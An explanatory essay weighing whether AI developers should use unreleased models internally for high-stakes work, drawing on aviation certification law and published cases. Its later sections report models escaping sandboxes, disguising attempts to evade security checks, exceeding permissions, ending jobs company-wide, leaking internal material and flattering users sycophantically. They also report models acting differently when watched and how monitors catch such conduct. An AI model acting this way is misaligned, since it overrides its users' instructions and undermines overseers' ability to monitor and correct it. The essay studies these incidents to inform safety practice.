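# Whether AI developers should test their own systems in high-stakes use before releasing them

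## The question and the argument for developers going first

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company that builds one normally has its own staff use it before the public can. Engineers have it write code, researchers have it run experiments, and the marketing department may have it edit video. This stage, when an AI system is available for real work only within the company that developed it, is called internal deployment. General release comes later, when the public or any paying customer can use the system.

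Should developers have to use their own systems internally for important work before general release? The argument for requiring this is that real use exposes faults, and the developer should be the first to encounter them, just as an aircraft maker flies a new design before selling it. The opposing view is that long internal use is itself a main source of danger. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, accepts part of this view in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, writing that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

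### From training to release

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean the training data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training makes the base model usable. Developers train it further on chosen examples, reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, alternating between training and testing until the results meet their specification. In system integration, they join the model to a chat window, filters, web access and software that lets it plan and act. With enough of that software, the result is an agent, a system that carries out a task over many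 steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The fifth stage is deployment, and the sixth is monitoring and updates.

Bengio and colleagues place internal and external deployment both in the fifth stage. But Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for "weeks or months" before a possible public release.

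Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published dates for one case, that of Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model (a system card is a developer's report on a model's test results, risks and safeguards) describes how early signs in training of a very capable model worried the company. It therefore held a 24-hour review before wide internal use, which it had never done before. With earlier models, it had let staff start as soon as its tests during training came out well. During the review, only a small group had access while specialists in alignment (whether a model pursues what its makers intend), interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments. Research leaders read the findings, and the company lifted the restriction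 on access.

Anthropic's staff began using the model on 24 February 2026, and the company announced it 42 days later, on 7 April. Delaney and colleagues base their figure of "at least six weeks" on these dates. But the staff first received an early version, and Anthropic kept changing the model's training while they used it, so they tried a series of models. Some outside pilot users also had earlier versions, so use before the announcement was not purely internal. At the end of this period, Anthropic decided against general release and gave the model to a number of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work only.

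Other published intervals are less precise. OpenAI spent about six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Delaney and colleagues count this as internal use. For GPT-5 they give three weeks of safety testing by contractors, but note that this covers only the time METR, an outside testing organisation, had access. OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer. OpenAI says only that it rolled out GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of September 2026, internally "weeks before launch" (*GPT-6 Astra*). Its engineers used Astra to trace a memory fault that was slowing one of the company's products, and other teams used it to cut three hours of camera footage into a promotional video.

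According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company first ran alignment tests that could block internal use, then began a restricted internal deployment, and then made the model more widely available to staff as a coding agent. Outside the company, a limited set of organisations got the model first, according to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). This is staged access, which means widening the group of users step by step and deciding at each step whether to go on, stop or go back.

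A model may never reach general release. In August 2025, *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) pointed to an OpenAI model with gold-medal skill in competition mathematics that the public would not get for months, and argued that a company whose model speeds up its own research has a strong reason to keep it from competitors. Researchers in the field seem to expect more of this. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the matter in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment. The sample is small, but the finding matters for any rule that takes effect at release, because such a rule would not cover a model that its developer never intends to release. A developer can also make a separate release decision for each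 configuration of a model. Anthropic (2026), for example, describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model.

### Four terms, four cases

The wording of "internal deployment" above follows *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which defines it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same words and distinguishes internal deployment, when the tool performs tasks and produces value, from development, when it exists but nobody runs anything on it yet.

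*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines internal deployment by the task, regardless of who else has access. A model counts as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks", which materially shape the developer's research, development or operating infrastructure, such as generating training data or maintaining the core systems. A model that is already on sale can therefore count. Delaney and colleagues also extend the term from unreleased models to released ones that staff run with extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. Both choices make sense for people who want to know what risks a company is running. Exclusive access is what matters for deciding who should go first, because a developer can encounter a fault before its customers do only if they do not yet have the system.

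Three more terms need fixing:

- High-stakes use is use in which a failure could cause serious harm to people, property, security or the integrity of important work. Kwon and Casper's examples from inside AI companies include automating research, running critical business processes and handling sensitive private data.
- Dogfooding, from the software trade's phrase about eating one's own dog food, is a company's everyday use of its own product, whatever the stakes, to find faults before customers do.
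- A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a system's abilities or behaviour under set conditions, which somebody runs before the system does real work.

These terms describe different aspects of an activity (who has access, what could go wrong, what the use is for, and whether it is real work), so several can apply to the same activity.

| Case | Internal deployment? | High-stakes use? | Dogfooding? | Pre-deployment evaluation? |
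|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model writes the company's production code | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the company means to sell it | No |
| A staff chatbot suggests lunch | Yes, if only staff have it | No | Yes, if it is the company's product | No |
| A team attacks a model in a sealed test | No | No | No | Yes |
| A paying partner has early access | No | Depends on the partner's work | No | No |

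Production code runs a company's live services, so an error in it can disrupt those services for customers or create a security vulnerability. The lunch chatbot, like the coding model, meets the definition of internal deployment, but a company could run it for a year and learn almost nothing about how the same model behaves with privileged access to a server. The chatbot would not count under Charnock and colleagues' definition, because recommending lunch is not a privileged task.

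A model being attacked in a sealed test isn't doing real work, though the team attacking it is. A failure of containment could still hurt someone. Evaluation and use can be hard to tell apart in practice. One assessment in Anthropic's 24-hour review replayed a week of prompts that staff had earlier given to coding agents during real work. This still counts as an evaluation because the model was only re-running the prompts under observation.

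The paying partner is outside the company, and its early access is a step in staged access rather than general release, because the developer chose the partner and other customers cannot simply buy the same access. For questions of consent, an outsider is anyone who neither works for the developer nor agreed to take part in its testing. The partner is not an outsider in this sense because it agreed to take part, but its own customers most likely did not agree.

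### The argument in five premises

In July 2026 OpenAI published its own account of why internal use matters, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff had been using, under monitoring, a model that could work on a task alone for very long periods. It did things that the company's evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, added safeguards and then restored limited access. Much of the argument for developers going first is already in that story, though OpenAI leaves out the moral part. Set out in full, it has five premises:

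1. Real use reveals failures that tests miss.
2. The developer can notice and stop them sooner than outside users can.
3. The harm falls on the developer, which agreed to the risk and profits from the system.
4. The harm can be contained or undone.
5. Bearing the risk makes the developer more careful and its assurances more credible.

The premise about real use is a factual claim, and the mechanism behind it is that tests have set conditions and are usually short, while work is long, untidy and connected to other systems. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance in pre-deployment tests often seems to overstate how useful a system is in practice because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real deployment, which would let dangerous abilities go undetected. The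 weak version of the premise is that real use reveals some failures that existing tests missed, and the strong version adds that no better test would have found them.

Premise 2 compares how well developers and outside users can notice and stop problems. A developer has the complete logs and the people who trained the model, and can turn the model off, whereas an outside user can only contact support. Noticing a problem and stopping it are separate abilities, though, and a company that can turn the model off may not look at the logs.

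The third premise combines claims about who is harmed, consent and fairness. All three rest on the common moral view that it is more acceptable to take a risk oneself, for one's own gain, than to impose it on a stranger. The developer is a company, which consents through its managers, and their consent may not cover an engineer whose files an agent deletes. The premise also concerns only harm to the developer, so it gives no support to the extent that harm reaches outsiders.

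Containing a harm, which means limiting how far it spreads while it is happening, is also different from undoing it afterwards. A harm is reversible if somebody who notices it can then undo it or fully make up for it, with effort and expense that are small compared with the harm. For example, deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup. Nobody can make a secret private again once it has become public, so the developer can only try to contain the harm.

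Premise 5 involves both an incentive and a signal. People who will suffer from a fault have an incentive to look harder for it. The signal is to outsiders, for whom a company's safety claim means more when the company has staked its own servers on it. A developer that bears a risk in secret may become more careful, but it gains no credibility, since outsiders can't see what it staked.

The premises depend on one another. If the developer can stop a failure early, less harm needs undoing, so the second premise supports the fourth. If the harm falls on outsiders, consent no longer supports the argument, and the developer has much less incentive to be careful. Premises 4 and 5 are also in some tension, because the more completely a developer can undo any damage, the less it risks by using the system, and the less its willingness to do so shows. The argument therefore requires that the possible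 damage be bad enough for the developer to mind but limited enough to put right.

### Permissible, necessary, sufficient

People who favour developers going first may be defending any of three conclusions about developers using their own systems in high-stakes work: that it is permissible, that it is necessary before release, or that it is sufficient for release. Each conclusion draws on the premises differently.

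Own use is permissible if a developer does no wrong by giving an unreleased model serious work inside the company. This depends mostly on who bears the harm. A party may take even a grave and lasting risk if it has agreed to it, as a mountaineer may. If some of the harm can reach outsiders, that consent is no longer enough, and the justification has to rest on the developer's ability to contain or undo the harm. The third and fourth premises can therefore partly substitute for each other, and permissibility is most in doubt when both fail because the harm can reach outsiders and nobody can reverse it. Finding hidden failures is a reason to take the risk, and catching them early reduces it. Whether own use makes the developer more careful or more credible hardly affects whether it is permissible.

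Calling own use necessary means that a developer should not release a model without it. This claim needs the strong reading of the premise about real use, on which staff find failures that matter after release and that neither better tests nor a few willing partners would find equally well. Partners are a serious alternative because their use is just as real, and the reason to prefer staff is that the developer can supposedly notice and stop trouble faster. The premise about bearing risk gives a separate reason to require own use, since someone might demand it as a kind of pledge even if the tests were perfect. Under such a requirement, release depends on own use being permissible, so if a model is too dangerous for its own makers to use in earnest, they may not release it. The rule would also have to specify the kind of use, because a developer could meet a bare demand for internal deployment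 with the lunch chatbot.

The five premises do not establish sufficiency, the claim that a model is ready for everyone once it has come through the developer's own use. The first premise is that real use reveals failures. Sufficiency requires something like the converse, that if staff met no serious failures, the public will not either. For that to hold, staff must have used the same system that goes on sale, but Kwon and Casper report that internal versions often run with fewer safeguards and far wider access than customers' versions. The staff's tasks and intentions must also resemble the public's, and the use must last long enough for rare failures to appear. Finally, the developer must report candidly what it saw, and only the half of premise 5 about credibility supports that.

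OpenAI does not go that far. It calls pre-deployment evaluations "essential" and asks developers to pair them with limited, monitored deployment and the ability to pause or roll back. That is closer to the claim of necessity, but the principle concerns limited access in general and does not require the users to be the developer's own staff, as they were in OpenAI's example.

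## What aviation law requires before an aircraft is sold

Aircraft makers are the usual example of developers trying their own products first, and US law sets out in detail what they have to do. To market a new design, a company needs a type certificate, which is the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of the design. The procedure is in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, mostly in *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, available in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the code. The rules don't require anyone who designed the aircraft to fly in it, so in that respect they are laxer than the comparison implies, but they are much stricter in several others.

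### Flying comes late

Before certification flights start, section 21.35 requires the applicant to show that the aircraft meets the structural requirements, complete the necessary ground inspections and tests, and show that the aircraft conforms to the type design, meaning the drawings, specifications and other data that define the product. The applicant must also have given the FAA a report on the flight tests it has already made. For transport aircraft, the category that includes airliners, the applicant's own test pilot signs this report. The maker's crew has therefore already flown the aircraft, at the maker's risk, before the certification flights begin.

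The applicant then carries out every flight test that the FAA finds necessary. It must also let the FAA carry out any inspection or test of its own. An FAA order (2005) sets out the duties and training of the staff who do this. Most of this is pre-deployment evaluation rather than use, because the crew flies chosen manoeuvres under chosen conditions and nobody is relying on the aircraft for transport.

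For each flight test, except in gliders and balloons, the applicant must show that the crew can escape in an emergency and use parachutes. Section 21.37 requires the applicant to provide an appropriately certificated pilot to do the flying. Because this requirement concerns competence, a company can meet it by hiring a pilot who had no part in the design. The rule doesn't require the people who build an aircraft to be the first to trust their lives to it, though that may be a good idea.

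The applicant's test pilot has an unusual power to halt testing. If the pilot is "unable or unwilling" to make a required flight test, the applicant must stop the tests until it shows that it has taken corrective action. The rule sets no standard for the pilot's reasons. The applicant must also stop the tests if the aircraft fails to meet the requirements in a way that would make further data meaningless or further flying unduly hazardous.

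Besides flying the aircraft, the applicant for a certificate must submit the design, test reports and calculations, and sign a statement that it has complied with the requirements. The FAA must then find that the design meets those requirements, or that something else makes up for any shortfall, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. After certification, the certificate holder must report certain failures, such as fires and engine failures, within 24 hours of determining that they happened. Aviation law thus treats the maker's own flying, the counterpart of an AI developer testing its own system in high-stakes use, as necessary for release but far from sufficient.

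### Function and reliability testing

One part of the programme, function and reliability testing, comes closer to ordinary use. The FAA's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (2010), a proposal to extend this testing to more aircraft, describes it as simulating a new design's typical service before final approval. A test plan lists how many times the crew will do each thing the aircraft is likely to do for its owners, such as taking off and landing, flying at night and in rain, operating in hot, cold and humid air, and restarting engines in flight. By this stage the aircraft must be in a "mature" configuration that has already passed much of its certification. The tests are meant to find deficiencies that the engineering tests on the ground and in the air may have missed.

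Section 21.35 requires at least 300 hours of this flying for an aircraft with a type of turbine engine that no certificated aircraft has used before, and at least 150 hours for other aircraft. Gliders and the smaller classes of slow aeroplane are exempt.

The requirement dates from 1947, when the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made the airworthiness rules, introduced a "service test". A study of accidents and maintenance problems in fairly new models had found that a new aircraft could have extensive problems when it first entered service. The Board concluded that testing reliability before certification could probably prevent accidents. It had thus reached the first premise, that real use reveals failures that tests miss, from accident records. But it responded by requiring a better test, rather than requiring makers to operate the new aircraft as an airline for a few months.

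European guidance brings testing closer to real use. According to Bentley (2023), writing for an aviation training firm, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) advises that the aircraft should be tested in the variety of uses, including training, that it is likely to meet in routine service. An operator should help to define the conditions where possible, and at least 150 of the 300 hours should be on a dedicated aircraft in production configuration. The British CAA's *GM 21.A.35(b)(2) Objective and Content of Function and Reliability Testing* likewise calls for a continuous schedule on an aircraft "very close to the final type design, operated as though it were in service". These flights still carry no paying passengers.

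The best evidence in the FAA's papers on how much this testing finds comes from the Eclipse 500, a very light jet that the agency certificated in 2006. In 1950 the Civil Aeronautics Board had exempted aircraft of 6,000 pounds or less because it expected them to be mainly personal aeroplanes and thought the burden on makers would outweigh the safety gained. The Eclipse was light enough to be exempt, even though it was a jet with complex, integrated electronics, and it had trouble soon after entering service. The FAA reviewed seven of its problems and judged that the testing might have revealed five, including faults in the brakes, tyres and trim controls. It thought the testing was less likely to have caught the other two, the autopilot's sensitivity to turbulence and an error in the software logic for the throttle position, because the crew would have had to reproduce the conditions that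 triggered them.

One of those two was a software fault that depended on a particular state of the system. AI failures often depend on such states, which is a reason to expect a given number of hours of testing to reveal less about an AI model than about a set of brakes.

The maker, Eclipse Aviation, had done some of this testing voluntarily. According to the FAA's *Function and Reliability Flight Testing for Turbine-Powered Airplanes* (2011), the final version of the rule, the company flew 100 hours before certification and 100 after. Because the aircraft had a new type of engine, the full requirement would have been 300 hours, all before certification. The FAA treated the shortcomings of the voluntary programme as direct evidence for a compulsory one. One company, which later went into liquidation, is limited evidence, but the case does show that a developer may test for less time than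 the rule would require when it can choose the length of its own trial.

The FAA also estimated that a typical programme of 165 hours would cost about $317,000, and that catching a single fault in the Eclipse's airspeed and angle sensors before certification would have been worth about $1.6 million. The second figure depends on the agency's judgement that the testing had a 70 per cent chance of finding the fault. Since the Eclipse had a new engine, it is fairer to compare that benefit with the cost of the longer programme, about $634,000. The estimated benefit is still well above the cost, even though it counts only one fault.

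Cessna objected that if a manufacturer put a proven turbine engine into a simple, proven aeroplane, another 150 hours of testing would probably reveal nothing that proper certification tests had not. Another commenter thought that an experienced manufacturer wouldn't have had Eclipse's problems. The FAA replied that the requirement did not depend on an applicant's expertise. It partly agreed with Cessna that complexity might be a better criterion than weight or engine type, but expected that people would find it very hard to agree on what counts as a complex system. It therefore extended the testing to small aircraft with turbine engines, a criterion that is easy to check. The weight limit had also been easy to check, but it stayed in place for sixty years while small aircraft changed. Anyone who writes a rule for AI models will have to choose between a threshold that goes out of date and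 a description that people can argue over, and AI models change much faster than light aircraft.

Flight hours are a crude measure of experience. EASA faced this problem when it drafted guidance for vertical take-off aircraft, many of which can fly only briefly. Its *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Proposed Certification Memorandum CM-21.A-B-003 Issue 01* records that some commenters wanted fewer hours, or a count of flights instead. An AI developer would similarly have to choose whether to measure experience by weeks of internal access, number of tasks or kinds of task. Weeks are the easiest to report but probably the least informative.

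### Keeping strangers out of the way

These test flights could still kill people who have nothing to do with the manufacturer. To limit this risk, the eCFR's *§ 91.305 Flight test areas* allows flight tests only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic.

Test aircraft normally fly under an experimental certificate, which permits flight for a stated purpose before the design is approved. The eCFR's *§ 21.191 Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* lists research, crew training and flights to show function and reliability among the purposes. Section 91.319 limits these flights, and the flight school Angle of Attack reproduces its text, with a July 2025 amendment, in *Aircraft Having Experimental Certificates*. The aircraft must stay within an area assigned by the FAA until it is shown to be controllable at all its normal speeds and in every planned manoeuvre,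 and to have no hazardous characteristics. Without special permission, it may not fly over densely populated areas, in congested airways, at night or on instruments. The operator must tell air traffic control and everyone on board that the aircraft is experimental.

While a full type certificate is pending, a maker can get a provisional one once a prototype has flown for at least 50 hours, or 100 hours for the class that covers transport aircraft. For transport aircraft, the maker must also already hold a certificate for another aircraft of the same category, and the official flight tests must be in progress. The eCFR's *§ 91.317 Provisionally certificated civil aircraft* then lets the maker demonstrate the aircraft to prospective buyers and lets crews train on it, including in simulated airline service. Real airline service needs special authorisation. The aircraft may carry only people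 who have a proper interest in the permitted operations or whom both the maker and the FAA have authorised, and the operator must tell each of them that the certificate is provisional. If the maker or the FAA decides that safety requires a change, the aircraft may not fly until the maker has made the change and the FAA has approved it.

The law gives people on board a test flight information and lets them decline to go, while it protects people on the ground by keeping the flight away from them. Nobody asks a town for its consent to a test flight, because the flight isn't supposed to go near the town.

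### "Test flights" for AI

Several writers have asked for something similar in AI. One is Kevin Frazier, then a clerk on the Montana Supreme Court, in *Avoiding disaster by mandating AI testing*, an undated Butler Eagle opinion piece from Rishi Sunak's time as British prime minister. He points to a Boeing 787 that had a fire on board during a test flight in 2010, before airlines could fly the model. He argues that AI developers should not make the public test their systems, just as the Wright brothers did not make the public test their planes. But the "test flights" he wants to make mandatory are model evaluations. Developers would test for dangerous capabilities, share the results with outside researchers and have an independent auditor review them. This is closer to the FAA's compliance tests than to giving a model serious work inside the company.

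*The Right Stuff for AI* (December 2023), by Michael O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, comes closer to the idea that developers should use their own systems. It draws three lessons from military flight testing: standards should cover the human operator as well as the machine, testers should use realistic tasks rather than ideal conditions, and they should widen the "envelope" of safe performance step by step. An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, heights and loads within which it can fly safely. Testers begin in the middle, where they are most confident in the design, so a first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit of the airfield and a landing. They then move outwards, and what they learn sets the limits for ordinary operators.

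Neither writer proposes that a developer should depend on an unreleased system for its own important work, and the aviation rules don't require the equivalent of aircraft makers. The rules support thorough evaluation followed by a long rehearsal of service. Anyone who also wants real high-stakes use before release needs a further argument, for example that nobody can rehearse an AI company's work convincingly enough.

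### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

A type certificate applies to a fixed design. Unless the FAA agrees otherwise, the applicant may not alter the aircraft between showing that it conforms to the design and presenting it for the FAA's tests, and a sufficiently extensive change requires a new certificate. AI developers could match this, and could even do better in one way. They can freeze a model's weights (the numbers set in training) and copy them exactly, whereas no two aircraft off a production line are quite identical. At present they don't always do so, as the changing versions of Claude Mythos Preview show. The software around a model also affects what it does, so giving a frozen model new tools makes it a different system. These are problems with developers' practice, and a rule could require developers to run a final period of internal use on the version they mean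 to sell.

In the United States, no agency has to approve a frontier AI model before release. Aircraft makers also do most of their own testing and certify their own compliance, but an outside certifier must make the final finding. Outside testers such as METR examine some AI models before release, but developers don't need a certificate from them. Certification can also fail. The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX even though Boeing had left a piece of flight-control software out of the pilots' manuals.

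A test crew also shares the danger of the flight. The crash of a Gulfstream test aircraft in 2011 killed all four people on board. An engineer who gives an AI agent access to a company server may lose a week's work, or conceivably a job. The people who build, test or approve an AI system bear less personal risk, which weakens the argument that developers will be careful for their own sake. The pilot's right to refuse a flight is easier to copy. A rule could name someone in the company whose refusal stops internal use until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. OpenAI's pause after its long-running model misbehaved had a similar effect, but the company itself decided when to stop and when to start again.

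AI has a *bounded test area* in sealed evaluations, where the model runs on isolated computers. That boundary largely disappears once the model begins real work, since a coding agent needs access to the company's systems to be of much use, and that access may also let it reach the internet. Test aircraft can be kept far from towns, but distance offers no protection from an agent with a network connection. Aviation has a milder version of this conflict because testing an aircraft in realistic service requires real airports, and the rules handle it with approved procedures for take-offs and approaches over populated areas. An AI developer can limit a model's permissions and widen them as evidence comes in, much as a test aircraft's assigned area could be enlarged. But the company sets those limits itself, and they are only as reliable as the software that enforces them.

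Known physics is the hardest feature to supply for AI. Engineers can calculate much of what an aircraft will do before it leaves the ground, so each test flight checks a prediction, and a correct prediction gives them some reason to trust the next one. This makes it sensible to widen the flight envelope in steps. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting how far a model's behaviour on one task will carry over to a slightly different one. O'Connor concedes most of this. He writes that the same input can give different outputs for opaque reasons, that undesired behaviour can occur even inside the supposed limits, and that a system which keeps learning may have an envelope that keeps moving. He leaves open whether the cause is the nature of AI, a lack of good instruments or a lack of decades of experience, and takes hope from medicine, where researchers have learned a great deal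 about the human body despite its complexity. But they learned much of that by trying treatments on large numbers of people, which would favour wide and varied use over a small expert crew.

An aircraft's wing also bends by the same amount whether or not an inspector is watching. If AI models can tell when they are being watched, as Bengio and colleagues suggest, they may behave differently in a rehearsal than in real service. That would be a better reason for real internal use than anything in the aviation rules. It would also make 300 uneventful hours harder to interpret, because the model may have behaved well only while its developer was watching.

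## What a developer's own use can and cannot show

The argument for going beyond long rehearsals like aviation's and using an unreleased model for real work depends on the first premise, that real use reveals failures that tests miss. The long-running model that OpenAI described in July 2026 is probably the clearest published example.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had announced about two months before publishing the account that this model had disproved a conjecture in geometry by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A limited group inside the company was using the model under monitoring. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed-off computing environment in which an agent works. This model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

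In one of OpenAI's two main examples, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions. It took about an hour to find a weakness in the sandbox and then published its result.

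In the other example, the model was trying to solve a problem. Other systems had already submitted successful solutions, but these were private, and the model tried to get them from the system that ran the evaluation. When a security check blocked the attempt, the model disguised its next one. It wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was trying to avoid the check. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking actions one at a time is not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved.

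OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures it had seen into new evaluations. It found that its models got worse at remembering their instructions over long sessions, and trained this model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also gave users better ways to inspect what the model had done in a long session.

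To test the monitoring, OpenAI reran "a small set" of the internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model started a second agent with looser permissions than the job needed. In another, it explored other machines assigned to the same employee and tried unsuccessfully to get into colleagues' machines, for no good reason. In a third, it ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

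OpenAI is reporting on itself here, and it gives almost no counts. It doesn't say how many staff used the model, for how many hours, how often the model misbehaved, or how many tasks were in the replay, so readers can't work out a failure rate for before or after the pause. The embarrassing parts are easier to believe than the reassuring ones, since a company has little reason to invent a story in which its model gets out of a sandbox.

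The replay is also a fairly easy test. OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to these failures and then tried them on tasks that had produced the same failures, so the results are weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle new kinds of failure. The company warns that a rerun might not repeat the original misbehaviour, because the model's output is partly random and the reconstruction was imperfect. The clean record since access resumed is reliable only if the monitors detected whatever went wrong.

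The case still shows that real use reveals some failures that existing tests missed, but it is weaker evidence that no better test would have found them. OpenAI later built better tests and says that improving the model's results on them made it safer in use. The public posting happened and came to light during what the company calls "an internal evaluation", a test long and realistic enough for the model's persistence to matter.

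Tests are also becoming more like actual use. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic now recommends judging whole simulated conversations, with a second model playing the user, because a model may refuse a request at first and then comply after several follow-up questions.

OpenAI learned from real use what to test for. Once somebody has seen a failure, a test for it is often easy to write, but the next model may fail in a way nobody has thought of. This is a decent argument for some real use before each release of a substantially new model.

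### What Anthropic's staff found

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview is more informative because it includes some rates. Anthropic counted "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal deployment, nearly all involving earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it ended every similar job running at the company, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, the model published internal technical material on a public site against the wishes of the employee it was working for.

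Anthropic's 24-hour review before wide internal use missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only once staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic explains that the automated auditor, which plays the user, cannot easily simulate a very long session, and that the worst behaviours are so rare that it takes many sessions to see one. It adds that restricting access to a small group for safety also reduces the variety of tasks, and that a one-day limit encourages people to look for blatant failures.

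Automated monitoring found the model trying to get round restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its responses, and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 2 per million. It found clear attempts to cover up a violation in fewer than one in a million records of coding sessions. A test suite of 100,000 sessions exactly like that work would have had at most about a one in ten chance of containing even one such attempt. Staff who use a model all day produce far more sessions than most test suites do, and this may matter as much as the realism of their work.

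Anthropic knew of the tendency in some form before staff had the model. The model had tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05 per cent of training episodes, and Anthropic had noticed loosely similar behaviour but could not tell how it would carry over to real use. It then learned from staff use how serious the tendency could be.

Small-scale use by outside partners brought no reports of serious incidents of this kind. This is weak evidence for choosing staff over partners as the first users, because a small trial will usually miss a failure that occurs once in many thousands of tasks, whoever runs it.

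Anthropic has since made internal use a regular source of evidence. Its cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 all draw on monitoring of the model's behavior inside the company. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

After Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this serious. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. If so, staff could have written code with Mythos 5 for months without seeing it. Real use reveals the failures that the users' own tasks provoke, but finding others may require a specialised test.

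### When testers sense a fault

Finding a fault is of little use if the company releases the model anyway. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Automated evaluations generally looked good. Users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users given a new version with those of people on the old one. No evaluation measured sycophancy specifically. Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

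OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and went ahead with the launch, which it later called "the wrong call". It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The vibe checks were a form of pre-deployment evaluation, since the testers were examining the model rather than relying on it. But everyday use by staff produces much the same kind of evidence. Someone who works with a model for a week may feel that it has gotten worse without having a measurement to support that impression. The developer then has to decide how much weight to give the impression when the metrics are good.

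Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was letting the metrics overrule the vibe checks. But this is a judgment in hindsight, and people know about the testers' hunch because it turned out to be right. A single case can't show how reliable such hunches are in general, because that also depends on how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine.

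But the metrics were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update had, among other changes, added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of rating to measure success. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a measure of approval, whether or not it has become more useful. The testers' unease didn't come from those ratings, so it could reveal a fault that the ratings would not.

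Releasing a bad personality change was also a much worse error than delaying a good one. A week's delay would have done OpenAI little harm, but the release exposed a large part of the public to a bad change within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

A vague objection from an experienced tester seems enough to justify delaying a release, but rarely enough to justify cancelling it. During the delay, the developer can try to test the objection by collecting the conversations that bothered the testers, writing more like them, and counting how often the old and new versions respond differently. If it finds no problem within a fixed time, the release can go ahead.

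OpenAI committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, and it planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who want to give feedback before launch. The commitment to block launches needs some procedure for enforcing it, or a company in a hurry can always decide that the signals were too weak.

A tester's unease deserves more weight than her lack of it. When she feels that something is wrong, she has usually noticed something, even if she can't name it. But she may feel fine only because she hasn't had a conversation that would reveal the problem.

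### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company's staff use a model for weeks without noticing a problem, and its monitors raise no alerts. Statisticians have a simple way to work out what the company can conclude from this, provided that the uses are independent trials with the same chance of failure.

If that chance is p, the probability of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A larger p makes a clean record less likely, and the usual convention is to rule out any p that would give one less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest p not ruled out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n clean uses is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three".

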